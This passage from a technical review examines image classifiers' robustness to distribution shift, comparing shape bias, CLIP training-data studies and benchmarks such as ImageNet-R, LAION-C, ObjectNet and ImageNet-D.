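Standard accuracy fell steadily as shape bias rose. Among the networks without adversarial training, shape bias had no significant correlation with accuracy on corrupted images, but it correlated moderately with accuracy on a group of three tests (sketches, artistic renditions and Stylized-ImageNet). Part of that correlation may exist only because Stylized-ImageNet resembles the cue-conflict images used to measure shape bias.

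An individual network's shape bias is a poor guide to how well it handles corrupted images. A strongly adversarially trained network had a shape bias of 72% but got only 29% of corrupted images right. A network with a modern training recipe had a shape bias of 17% and got 50% right. The most accurate network, at 60%, was trained with a combination of two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, and had a shape bias of 52%.

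Among the adversarially trained networks, by contrast, accuracy on the sketch and rendition group and under adversarial attack was highest when shape bias was near 50%, and lower when shape bias was either weaker or stronger. These networks were all trained in nearly the same way, so the pattern may reflect the strength of the adversarial training. Kim and colleagues found that adversarial training raises the cue-conflict score even more than methods designed to promote the use of shape.

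*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) compared augmentations and found that as shape bias increased, robustness to changes in style usually improved, but robustness to noise declined. Averaging robustness over many kinds of shift can hide both effects.

### When texture is the more reliable cue

Some distortions damage shape more than texture. Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024), in *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained two ResNet-50s on 64 classes of animals and 64 of manufactured objects. They replaced about half of the shape-biased network's training images with versions that emphasised contours, and about half of the texture-biased network's with versions cut into small squares and shuffled.

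The shape-biased network was more accurate on average across 15 types of corruption (45.6% against 41.3%). Its lead was larger for Gaussian noise (32.1% against 23.4%) and snow (39.5% against 28.3%). The texture-biased network did better on all four types of blur and on elastic distortion, which warps the image as if it were printed on rubber. Its lead was largest for zoom blur (50.8% against 44.2%) and negligible for defocus blur.

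Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the loss of reliable contours in blurred and warped images. They also note that these images may look more like the texture-biased network's training images. To check the pattern, they trained networks with two restricted versions of AugMix. One changed only colours and tones, which should favour shape, and the other only moved, slanted or rotated the image, which should favour texture. The second network again did better on blur, scoring 66.9% against 50.9% on motion blur. The network trained with the full version of AugMix, which uses both kinds of change, had the highest average.

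How useful each cue was also depended on the class. Qiu and colleagues trained separate networks on images containing mainly shape or mainly texture and tested each on the same kind of image. For animals, accuracy was 68% with shape and 75% with texture, whereas for manufactured objects it was 72% with shape and 64% with texture. When they corrupted the images, shape's advantage for manufactured objects grew, with accuracy at 33% for shape and 20% for texture, but texture remained slightly better for animals. A zebra and a horse have similar outlines, so a network that ignored stripes would have trouble telling them apart.

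### Newer ways to train for shape

To encourage the use of shape, Li, Liu and Lee (2025), in *Learning More by Seeing Less*, trained a ResNet-18 on line drawings before training it on the photographs they came from. Its accuracy on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, was 73.6%, compared with 68.8% for a network trained only on photographs. Its accuracy on line drawings was also higher (29.5% against 16.7%), though it had already been trained on such drawings. Starting with images in the style of Picasso, Matisse or Mondrian helped less, so an unusual style alone doesn't seem to explain the benefit. On ImageNet, with a different network, the gain was only about one percentage point.

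The only evidence that this network prefers shape comes from the disputed cue-conflict test, limited to seven classes. The study claims better robustness but does not test the network on corrupted images or newly collected photographs.

In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) used event cameras, which record brightness changes at each pixel instead of complete pictures and therefore mostly capture edges. They started with a network trained on event-camera recordings of ImageNet photographs shown on a monitor. They then trained a ResNet-34 on ordinary photographs to match both the photographs' labels and the first network's class probabilities. The ResNet-34's shape bias rose from 21% to 38%, and its accuracy on sketches rose from 23.7% to 28.1%. It was also more robust to fine-grained noise and JPEG compression. However, its standard accuracy fell from 73.9% to 69.7%, and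 it became more vulnerable to heavy pixelation, changes in contrast and elastic distortion.

Kihara and colleagues also tried a teacher network trained on edge drawings. It improved the ResNet-34's accuracy on sketches by 4.2 points, almost as much as the event-camera teacher did, but made the ResNet-34 more vulnerable to fine-grained noise. Adversarial training had the opposite effects. So a network can become more robust to sketches without becoming more robust to noise. The benefits of event-camera training were smaller in larger networks, and with a modern training recipe the gain on sketches shrank to 2.0 points.

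The broadest tests come from Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. Their method imitates the development of human vision from birth to age 25. Early training images are blurred, low in contrast and nearly colourless, and they become clearer as training continues. To imitate weak contrast vision, the method breaks each image into wave patterns of different widths and removes those weaker than a threshold:

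T = P_max · β · (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

Here P_max is the strength of the strongest pattern, t is the simulated age in months, and C is contrast sensitivity at that age, from 0 to 1. The constants β and λ set the starting threshold and how quickly it falls. At full sensitivity (C = 1), the threshold is zero and nothing disappears.

On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million images, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. One version of the visual diet raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. A second raised shape bias to 83% but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, and a third raised shape bias to 90%.

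Besides measuring the cue-conflict score, Lu and colleagues tested whether networks could recognize shapes hidden in the layout of a scene. The diet-trained network with the strongest shape bias identified the hidden shape in 36% of images, compared with 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14% for one trained on stylized images. The stylized network's poor result agrees with the earlier findings on visual anagrams. Under severe noise, blur and weather effects, a network trained on the diet was about twice as accurate as an ordinary one.

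Most of the increase in both shape bias and robustness came from the contrast changes, so practice with blurred images does not fully explain either increase. However, removing weak patterns may also directly teach a network to ignore noise, whether or not it uses shape more. When Lu and colleagues put the same range of simulated ages in random order, shape bias was lower, but this comparison does not show whether the order also affects robustness.

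Across all these methods, shape bias is a poor predictor of robustness in general. In stylized training, the variety of the images makes the network robust to corruption, and shape bias is probably a side effect of that variety. It is more plausible that relying on shape helps networks recognize sketches, where contours are almost the only information left. However, these experiments don't show whether it does, because each training method changes more than the network's use of shape.

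## What happens when photographs become sketches, paintings and cartoons?

Training a network to rely on shape raised its accuracy on sketches by a few percentage points. Training on captioned web images raised accuracy far more, without any special technique. The models trained on web images may have learned to handle unfamiliar styles, or they may simply have seen many drawings during training. Researchers have tested these explanations by changing what the training images contain.

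### Building the test sets

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each of the 1,000 ImageNet class names, and kept only black-and-white results. They deleted irrelevant pictures by hand from about 100 results per class, aiming for 50 per class, and filled gaps with flipped and rotated copies. The paper reports 50,000 images, though the released set has 50,889. AlexNet classified only 12.0% of the sketches correctly. It misclassified a stethoscope as a hook and an Afghan hound as a mop, perhaps because it focused on a curve in the first drawing and the fur in the second.

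ImageNet-R covers many more styles. The original ImageNet annotators had instructions to accept "photos only, no painting, no drawings", so for *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues searched mainly Flickr for the kinds of images those instructions excluded, including cartoons, graffiti, embroidery, origami, tattoos, sculptures and toys. Paid online workers picked out the correct examples, and graduate students checked them again. The dataset contains 30,000 images in 200 ImageNet classes. The team preferred classes with many renditions (strawberries rather than radiators) and avoided near-identical classes, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers, which few people can tell apart in cartoons. ImageNet-R also includes drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so good scores on both are not independent evidence.

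### Accuracy on photographs and renditions

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly classified 92.1% of photographs from those 200 classes, but only 36.1% of the renditions. Its internal features also separate the classes less clearly on the renditions. In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) recorded how often each connection in a layer carries an unusually strong signal for each class. The average difference between classes, measured as KL divergence (0 means identical patterns), was 0.227 on photographs and 0.078 on ImageNet-R. The photograph average covers more classes, so these figures show only roughly how large the fall is.

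*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) lists percentage scores for a slightly larger ResNet and two early CLIP models. Here "photographs" means the full ImageNet validation set.

| Model | Training images | Photographs | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 77.2 | 27.6 | 39.8 |
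| CLIP (ViT-B/32), OpenAI, 2021 | WIT | 63.4 | 42.3 | 69.2 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32), open version | LAION-400M | 62.9 | 49.4 | 73.5 |

OpenAI's model scored 14 points lower than the ResNet on photographs but 29 points higher on ImageNet-R. These figures are now dated, and *IronViT* (2026) compares more recent models zero-shot on ImageNet and four shifted sets, including ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. PE-Core and SigLIP2, two model families that learn directly from images and text, had the highest averages.

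### Copies and look-alikes

Early results suggested that the content of the training images mattered more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues found that training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many labelled images, raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R by only 1.1 points. Training a larger network on about a billion Instagram pictures raised its accuracy from 42.5% to 75.8%. ImageNet's collectors had tried to exclude renditions, but Instagram contains many. Without examining the Instagram pictures, the team could not tell whether ImageNet-R was a real shift from that network's training data.

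The simplest worry is that the test pictures themselves are in the training data. Radford and colleagues looked for near-copies of images from 35 test sets in CLIP's training collection. The median share was 2.2%, and the copies rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. But training images that aren't copies can also help, because a different sketch of a cat still teaches a model what sketched cats look like.

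In the 2023 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed look-alikes as well as copies. They used an existing CLIP model to turn every image into a vector and measured the similarity s of two images by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. For each test image t, they found its closest match in the ImageNet training set:

m(t) = max s(t, x), over all ImageNet training images x

For each test sketch, they then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to it than its closest match in ImageNet.

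The team started with LAION-400M, removed near-duplicates to leave about 200 million images, and added the ImageNet training set. They trained the same CLIP architecture from scratch on each version of the data, with the same settings. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Images removed | Number removed | Photographs | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Look-alikes of ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
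| Look-alikes of ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Look-alikes of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

Removing training images that closely resembled those in ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on that test by 5.4 points. Based on the usual trend for ImageNet-trained models, a model with 68.3% accuracy on photographs should recognise only about 14% of the sketches. CLIP still recognised 44.8%, so the look-alikes explain only a small part of its lead. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that the scale and diversity of CLIP's training data help it learn features that generalise better.

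### Training without renditions

The pruning had left many drawings that were not too close to a test image. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the whole style instead (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*).

First, one of the researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand. An image counted as "natural" if it kept its fine texture, and as a "rendition" if its texture was flat or simplified. Mixed cases, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible arm, counted as "ambiguous". Two colleagues relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority label matched the original for 93% of them.

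The team then trained classifiers on these labels to sort the 200 million images. They set the thresholds so that, in a validation sample, 98% of the images assigned to each style belonged to it. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. The other 127 million or so could not be classified with enough certainty to use.

The CLIP models in the table have the same architecture and settings but were trained on different sets of 57 million images. The table gives their average accuracy, in per cent, on five photographic test sets and seven sets of renditions, including ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R.

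| Training images | Photographic tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.9 | 22.0 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images swapped for renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6 | 40.7 |

The swap nearly doubled accuracy on renditions and hardly affected accuracy on photographs. Since the number of images stayed the same, the gain must come from their content. After the team removed some images of the wrong style from the test sets, the model trained on LAION-Natural scored 17.8% on renditions, and the model trained on the mixture scored 40.8%.

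The model trained on LAION-Natural could still recognise some renditions, since guessing would give 0.5% or less on these tests. But even 17.8% may be too high, because some drawings may have remained in the training data. On a separate test sample, only 95% of the images that the classifier accepted as natural were natural. The researchers also did not control which objects appear in each style, so some of the benefit of renditions could come from extra examples of particular classes.

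Training without renditions put models at about the same disadvantage with 57 million images as with 4 million. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect this disadvantage to persist in larger sets, but they did not have enough sorted images to test that.

### Why both results can be right

The two papers' measurements are compatible, although the 2024 paper presents its result as a direct challenge to the 2023 one. When the team ran the new classifiers on the old pruned collection, they found that at least 6.4% of its images were renditions, compared with 7.9% before pruning. Pruning had removed the drawings most like the test images, but the model still had about 12 million other renditions to learn from.

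Together, the experiments suggest that CLIP needs many renditions in its training data, though these need not closely match the test images. The 2024 result weakens the earlier explanation that scale and diversity let CLIP generalise to renditions, because a large and varied collection of photographs was not enough.

Photographs still help, as a further experiment found that models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. A model may learn what dogs look like mostly from photographs, learn how drawing changes an object's appearance from sketches of other objects, and combine the two to recognise a sketched dog. Neither study shows this, because the pruned collection could still contain sketches of dogs that were less similar to the test images.

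The meaning of a 70% score on ImageNet-R therefore depends on the model's training data. If a network had trained only on ImageNet, where clear renditions make up about 0.4% of the images by the strict count, that score would be good evidence that it can handle unfamiliar styles. For a CLIP model, the score mostly shows that the training images covered those styles. That is enough for someone who wants to sort cartoons, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle a style not found on the web.

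Models can do poorly on kinds of images that are rare in their training data. Radford and colleagues found almost no images in CLIP's training data that resembled those in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. CLIP classified 88% of the digits correctly, worse than logistic regression, a very simple classifier, on the raw pixels. Radford and colleagues called it naive to assume that a large, varied collection makes all data "effectively in-distribution". *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) likewise found that CLIP models were more robust than standard ImageNet models on natural shifts but generally not on its other tests.

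### Distortions that the web lacks

LAION-C is the benchmark of distortions meant to be rare even on the web. Li and colleagues built it from ImageNet validation photographs, which they grouped into 16 everyday classes, with 273 per class. They applied six distortions, each at five strengths, to produce about 131,000 images. The table compares people with GPT-4o, a general-purpose chatbot model from 2024, and EVA-G, a large vision transformer with the highest overall score. Accuracy is in per cent, averaged over the five strengths.

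| Distortion | What it does to the photograph | Average person | Best person | GPT-4o | EVA-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a small picture of similar colour | 50.8 | 58.0 | 42.8 | 48.8 |
| Glitch | Shifts blocks sideways and separates the colour channels | 71.0 | 78.7 | 65.1 | 70.8 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short, bent strokes | 43.6 | 55.3 | 45.4 | 53.6 |
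| Geometric shapes | Covers it with 150 to 1,000 circles, squares and stars | 34.3 | 40.4 | 54.2 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | Pastes on 100 to 1,200 scraps of other photographs | 29.1 | 35.7 | 36.5 | 53.4 |
| Checkerboard | Lightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid | 53.1 | 63.4 | 80.1 | 97.2 |
| All six | | 47.0 | 55.2 | 54.1 | 67.5 |

Nineteen students took the test in a dark room. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to click one of 16 icons, and could earn small bonuses for accuracy. They warmed up on other distortions, so they could not practise on the ones being tested. Each student classified 600 images, apparently with only two of the six distortions. If so, the "best person" for each distortion was the best of about six people, and the overall 55.2% combines the scores of different people.

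EVA-G's lead comes from the shapes, stickers and checkerboard. People did about as well as the best models on the other three distortions, and slightly better on the mosaic. The overall ranking also depends on the strength of each distortion, which Li and colleagues capped at a level where either people or a mid-sized vision transformer could only guess. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

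A model can score higher on these pictures without recognizing them the way people do. The stickers cover 66% to 92% of the object on average, and Li and colleagues suspect that models use whatever background remains visible. They also measured how often a model and a person were both right or both wrong on the same image, using kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. The values ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45, far below perfect agreement.

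It is hard to prove that the distortions are new to the models. Li and colleagues compared whole collections using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much two sets of images differ in the average and spread of their network features. LAION-C's distance from LAION was about 70, while ImageNet-C's was about 40. Their other argument, that models do worse on LAION-C, is weaker because models can also do badly on familiar distortions. If the distortions are new, EVA-G's results show that some robustness extends beyond familiar images, at least for distorted photographs, but they do not show that it extends to new styles of drawing.

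To check that the distorted pictures were still recognisable in principle, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP-based transformer on 336,000 other ImageNet photographs distorted in the same ways. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on mosaics, from 51% to 94% on vertical lines and from 25% to 67% on stickers. Its accuracy on undistorted photographs fell by only 0.6 points. The researchers ask developers not to train on LAION-C, because a high score would then no longer measure robustness to unfamiliar distortions.

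## What happens when one factor is changed on purpose?

To find out how much an unusual texture or pose matters by itself, researchers need images in which only that factor changes. The annotated photographs in ImageNet-X cannot provide this, because unusual features tend to occur together. A photograph of a sheared sheep may also show a shed, a person holding the sheep and an awkward pose, and any of these could explain a wrong answer. The factors are also spread unevenly across classes, as described earlier, which adds to the problem.

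Researchers have instead asked people to take photographs to order, rendered scenes by computer, and generated or edited pictures with AI.

### Photographs taken to order

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to photograph household objects in their own homes. An app assigned each worker an object and a room, which was a kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom. A box on the phone's screen then showed how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. The app chose at random among 50 rotations and three camera angles, so workers were as likely to be assigned an overturned chair in a kitchen as in a living room. They saw no example photographs, because examples might have influenced which chair they chose.

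The team collected 95,824 photographs and rejected about 48% of them, many because the worker had photographed a screen instead of a real object. The remaining 50,000 cover 313 classes. On the 113 classes shared with ImageNet, six ImageNet-trained networks scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's own photographs.

Barbu and colleagues attribute much of the drop to rotation, room and camera angle. For each class, they ranked the settings of each factor from best to worst, then averaged the results across classes. A ResNet-152's accuracy differed between the best and worst settings by about 20 points for rotation and about 15 points each for room and camera angle.

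This calculation exaggerates the effects, because the best and worst of a set of noisy results will differ even by chance. Each class has about 160 photographs, or 40 per room. If the network's true accuracy were 29% (its overall score) in every room and every class, a class's best and worst rooms would still differ by about 15 percentage points on average. Real classes differ in difficulty, which would reduce that figure somewhat, but the reported gap is still weak evidence that the room matters.

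The size of the overall drop is also disputed. Borji (2021) objected in *Contemplating real-world object classification* that many ObjectNet photographs show several objects, whereas ImageNet's usually show one. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs from the shared classes and tested networks on the boxes alone. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported, and 20 to 30 points higher than Borji's own results on the full photographs. One network's accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. But cropping also makes the object larger, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of clutter alone. Even with the boxes, accuracy remained far below that on ImageNet.

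Some of the labels are questionable too. *ObjectNet Dataset* (Borji, 2020), an earlier version of the critique, lists a wrongly labelled pillow, skirt and tray. It also lists pairs of classes that are easy to confuse, such as envelope and letter, and objects that people can hardly recognise. These examples don't show how many points models lose because of bad labels. In a preliminary test by Barbu and colleagues, seven people averaged about 95% when asked which objects were present, which suggests that most of the photographs are recognisable.

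Some later models do much better on ObjectNet. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *ImageNet-D* that a large CLIP model scores 66.9% on ObjectNet and 74.6% on ImageNet, while a ResNet-101 scores 32.3% and 67.7%. The CLIP model's accuracy drops less from ImageNet to ObjectNet, perhaps because it copes better with rotated objects or because its web training images included more of them. ObjectNet cannot show how either model handles unusual shapes or textures, because the workers photographed whatever they owned.

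### Rendered scenes

*PUG* (2023) used the Unreal Engine, software made for video games, to render 724 objects from 151 ImageNet classes. Its test set, PUG-ImageNet, has 88,328 images and varies one factor at a time, with 64 backgrounds, 18 object orientations, nine textures, seven sizes and seven light levels. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over each factor's settings.

| Model | ImageNet photographs | Object turned left or right | Object tilted sideways | Size | Texture | Light | Background |
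|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 38.0 | 22.9 | 35.7 | 27.0 | 13.6 | 29.5 |
| ViT-Large | 85.8 | 52.4 | 28.4 | 46.4 | 42.9 | 8.9 | 34.6 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 56.9 | 34.2 | 52.9 | 40.1 | 19.1 | 42.0 |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 72.8 | 51.8 | 26.4 | 50.6 | 41.1 | 4.3 | 33.0 |

The ResNet-50's drop from 81.5 to 27.0 cannot be attributed entirely to new textures. Rendered objects look unlike photographs, which may explain part of the gap, and the published comparison has no score for the same objects in their ordinary state. Factors are also hard to compare with each other because changes in texture and light have no common unit. All 11 models tested scored lowest on changes in light, but with gentler light levels those scores might have been among the highest.

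In *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) rendered 50 objects in each of 54 classes and fine-tuned 11 models on objects in a standard setting. They then tested the models on other objects, both in that setting and with one factor varied, though they did not vary texture. Average baseline accuracy, in the standard setting, was 82.7%. It fell by 50 percentage points when pose varied, 22 when the background varied and 20 when size varied, but by only 6 for position and 3 for the colour of the light.

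The result for pose is nearly the opposite of ImageNet-X's, where photographs with an unusual pose were easier than average. Both can be true, because people rarely photograph a bus upside down, so most of the unusual poses in ImageNet are probably mild. The fine-tuning may also have made the models worse at handling unusual poses, since it used images of each object in only one pose. Adding variety to the fine-tuning images helped, but even when half of them varied, large gaps remained for pose and size. When only some classes varied, the benefit extended only to very similar classes.

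### Generated images and the selection of hard ones

Image generators can produce pictures of unusual objects that look more like photographs. Zhang and colleagues built ImageNet-D with Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from written descriptions. They combined the 113 classes shared by ImageNet and ObjectNet with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, using descriptions such as "A knitted backpack" and "A backpack made of leather".

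On the initial pictures, the large CLIP model got 95.8% right when the background varied, 94.0% when the texture varied and 93.8% when the material varied, compared with 74.6% on ImageNet's photographs. To make the test harder, Zhang and colleagues kept only pictures that three CLIP models and an ordinary ResNet-50 had all misclassified. People then removed pictures that did not show the requested object, which left 3,764 background, 498 texture and 573 material images. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, for three models that were not used in the selection.

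| Model | ImageNet | New background | New texture | New material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.7 | 12.4 | 13.7 | 13.4 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-L/16) | 68.7 | 7.7 | 14.1 | 15.5 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 68.0 | 20.6 | 22.9 | 29.3 |

These drops of 39 to 61 points don't measure the effect of an unusual background, texture or material, because selection alone can produce drops just as large. Zhang and colleagues showed this themselves by selecting ordinary ImageNet photographs in the same way. The CLIP model in the table got only 11.1% of those right, compared with 21.9% of ImageNet-D as a whole. They present the comparison as evidence that generated pictures are as good as photographs at revealing shared weaknesses, which is a reasonable use of the test set. (Chat models such as LLaVA score much higher on ImageNet-D, but they had to choose between only two class names, whereas Tu,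 Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, gave LLaVA and CLIP the same four.)

Selecting pictures that models get wrong also tends to collect mislabelled ones, and *PUG* warns that generators often ignore part of a description. *ImageNet-D* (2024) therefore had up to ten workers judge each sampled picture, according to its supplement. They were asked whether they could recognise the object and whether someone could use it as intended. Agreement was 91%, so a minority of the labels may still be doubtful.

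Some of the failures probably come from the look of generated pictures in general. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 with about 111,000 extra generated pictures that the selecting models had classified correctly. Its accuracy rose from 8.6% to 27.9% on ImageNet-D, but only from 21.5% to 26.1% on ObjectNet's real photographs. With the same number of extra ImageNet photographs instead, it scored 10.4% on ImageNet-D and 24.8% on ObjectNet.

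Tests with well-controlled images can have the same selection problem. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) showed people and networks the same 3D object upright and rotated, without a background, so only the rotation could explain a difference. But EfficientNet had already misclassified half of the rotated images. Since this could make networks in general look worse than people, the study analysed the other half separately.

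### Edited copies of a photograph

Editing a photograph lets researchers compare each altered image with its original. *ImageNet-E* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) edited the background and the object's size, position and direction in ImageNet photographs. *Concept Regions Matter*, a November 2025 preprint by Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, introduced a larger set called COVAR. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used Emu2, an image-editing model, to give each one 20 new backgrounds while leaving the object unchanged. They then made 11 further versions of each result, for a total of 396,000 images.

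The accuracy of a CLIP model (ViT-B/16) fell by an average of 24 points with new backgrounds. It hardly changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others.

To find out whether the background was misleading the model, Agarwal and colleagues grouped similar patches of each picture and blocked one group at a time. If s is the similarity between the picture and a class name, and s_k is the similarity with group k blocked, that group's importance is

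w_k = (s − s_k) / Σ_j (s − s_j)

where the sum runs over all the groups. They counted an error as background-driven if the important groups lay mostly outside the object. The table gives results for OpenAI's version of the model, in per cent.

| Change to the photograph | Accuracy | Share of errors driven by the background |
|---|---|---|
| New background | 52.2 | 15.6 |
| New background, cropped | 54.8 | 13.1 |
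| New background, upside down | 35.2 | 14.2 |
| New background, new viewpoint | 26.1 | 16.8 |
| New background, smaller object | 25.0 | 33.9 |

Shrinking the object and changing the viewpoint reduced accuracy by similar amounts, but only shrinking made the model rely much more on the background, which accuracy alone would not show. In one example, the model recognised an African elephant on a railway track, but called it a freight car when the elephant was smaller.

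The first row is harder to explain. Replacing the background lowered the model's accuracy by 24 points, yet only about 16% of its remaining errors seem to come from relying on the background. Another 44% were confusions between classes that look alike, as judged by GPT-4o. The original backgrounds may have helped the model tell similar animals apart. Emu2 may also have altered details of the animals, despite its instructions. Asking Emu2 to redraw each photograph with the same kind of background would help separate these explanations, because any drop in accuracy would then come from the editing itself.

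### The same 100 objects, before and after

Paired images also show which answers changed, information that average accuracy leaves out. In an invented example, two classifiers label the same 100 objects before and after a change of texture, and accuracy falls from 80% to 70% for both.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 70 | 55 |
| Right before, wrong after | 10 | 25 |
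| Wrong before, right after | 0 | 15 |
| Wrong before and after | 20 | 5 |

The texture change made A fail on 10 of the 80 objects it had recognised, or 12.5%. B failed on 25 of its 80, or 31%, but it also recognised 15 objects that it had missed before. A new texture could help if, for example, it is more typical of the class than the old one. B is therefore much more sensitive to texture than A, although both lost 10 points of accuracy.

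The counts also affect how certain the drop is. If b objects change from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, among n objects in all, the drop is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives 3 points for A and about 6 for B, so the approximate 95% intervals run from 4 to 16 points for A and from −2 to 22 for B. An exact test calculates the probability that chance would divide the changed answers at least this unevenly if both directions were equally likely. That probability is 0.2% for A's split of 10 to 0 and about 15% for B's split of 25 to 15. With only 100 objects, the results are good evidence that A became less accurate, but not that B did.

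### Changing only shape or only pattern

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 seem to test whether classifiers still recognise an object when only its shape or only its surface pattern is changed. COVAR changes neither. The visual anagrams described earlier come closest to changing only shape, since both pictures in a pair consist of the same pieces, but they are generated paintings of animals.

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* changes objects' surfaces by filling each outline with random textures or colours. It tests only whether a model's features separate the object from its background, not whether the model can name the object. With the best models, simple classifiers trained on features from natural images still got 96% to 99% of the altered images right, though a baseline labelled "Area" reached 94%.

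Robotics researchers have built more closely controlled tests, but these change the surfaces around the object. *RoboStressBench* (2026) uses an image editor to cover a plain surface with a dense pattern, and re-annotates the picture if the target object moves. *Label-free Self-repair of Visual Fragility in World Action Models* (2026) changes the colour and texture of a simulated work surface while robot-control models attempt the same tasks from the same starting layouts. One series of textures keeps the colour the same, so a colour change cannot explain a failure in that series. A similar series for the objects themselves would help show whether a classifier that fails on a striped cup does so because of the stripes or their colour.

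## Are CLIP models more robust to changes in shape and pattern?

Few tests change only an object's shape or only its markings, so most of the evidence on how CLIP models handle these changes comes from the annotated photographs in ImageNet-X. In *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) used those annotations to compare 51 zero-shot CLIP models and 32 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet with 127 other ImageNet classifiers. They found that zero-shot CLIP models handle unusual shapes better than their overall accuracy predicts, but reported no such advantage for unusual patterns.

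### Measuring robustness to one factor

The zero-shot models were trained on WIT, OpenAI's private collection, or on subsets of LAION with 80 million to 2 billion images. In an extended version of the study, Tu and colleagues enlarged the pool to 84 zero-shot and 44 fine-tuned CLIP models. Most of the added models were trained on small to medium-sized web collections and are less accurate, which makes it easier to compare CLIP models with weaker classifiers. The 127 other classifiers include standard models trained only on ImageNet, models first trained on a much larger collection such as ImageNet-21K, and eight models trained with self-supervised methods such as SimCLR.

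These groups differ in overall accuracy, so Tu and colleagues adapted effective robustness to single factors. For each factor k, they plotted every model's accuracy on the photographs with that label against its accuracy on all of ImageNet-X, using the probit scale on both axes. If β_k(x) is the factor accuracy to expect from a model with overall accuracy x, the factor-level effective robustness of model f is

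ρ_k(f) = acc_k(f) − β_k(acc(f))

Suppose ordinary classifiers with 70% overall accuracy get 50% of the texture photographs right. If a CLIP model with the same overall accuracy gets 56% right, its ρ is +6 points.

Tu and colleagues judged which group was ahead by where the points fell on each plot. They fitted separate lines to the CLIP models trained on WIT and those trained on LAION, but did not quantify any group's lead.

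### Results for ten factors

The main analysis covers the ten factors with more than 150 photographs each. The counts come from the supplement to *A Closer Look*. The last column gives a rough standard error, in percentage points, for the gap between two models. This estimate assumes that only one of the two models is right on a fifth of the photographs, which gives √(0.2/n) for n photographs.

| Factor | Photographs | Zero-shot CLIP against the other models | Standard error of a gap |
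|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 6,476 | Ahead | 0.6 |
| Smaller object | 1,473 | Ahead | 1.2 |
| Shape | 696 | Ahead | 1.7 |
| Subcategory | 614 | Ahead | 1.8 |
| Texture | 286 | Ahead | 2.6 |
| Larger object | 157 | Ahead | 3.6 |
| Background | 15,441 | Level | 0.4 |
| Pattern | 6,571 | No lead reported | 0.6 |
| Pose | 16,080 | Behind | 0.4 |
| Partial view | 678 | Behind | 1.7 |

CLIP models' leads on texture and larger objects are based on the fewest photographs, however many models are compared. In the supplement, CLIP models also tend to be ahead on the six remaining factors, but these have only 40 to 125 photographs each.

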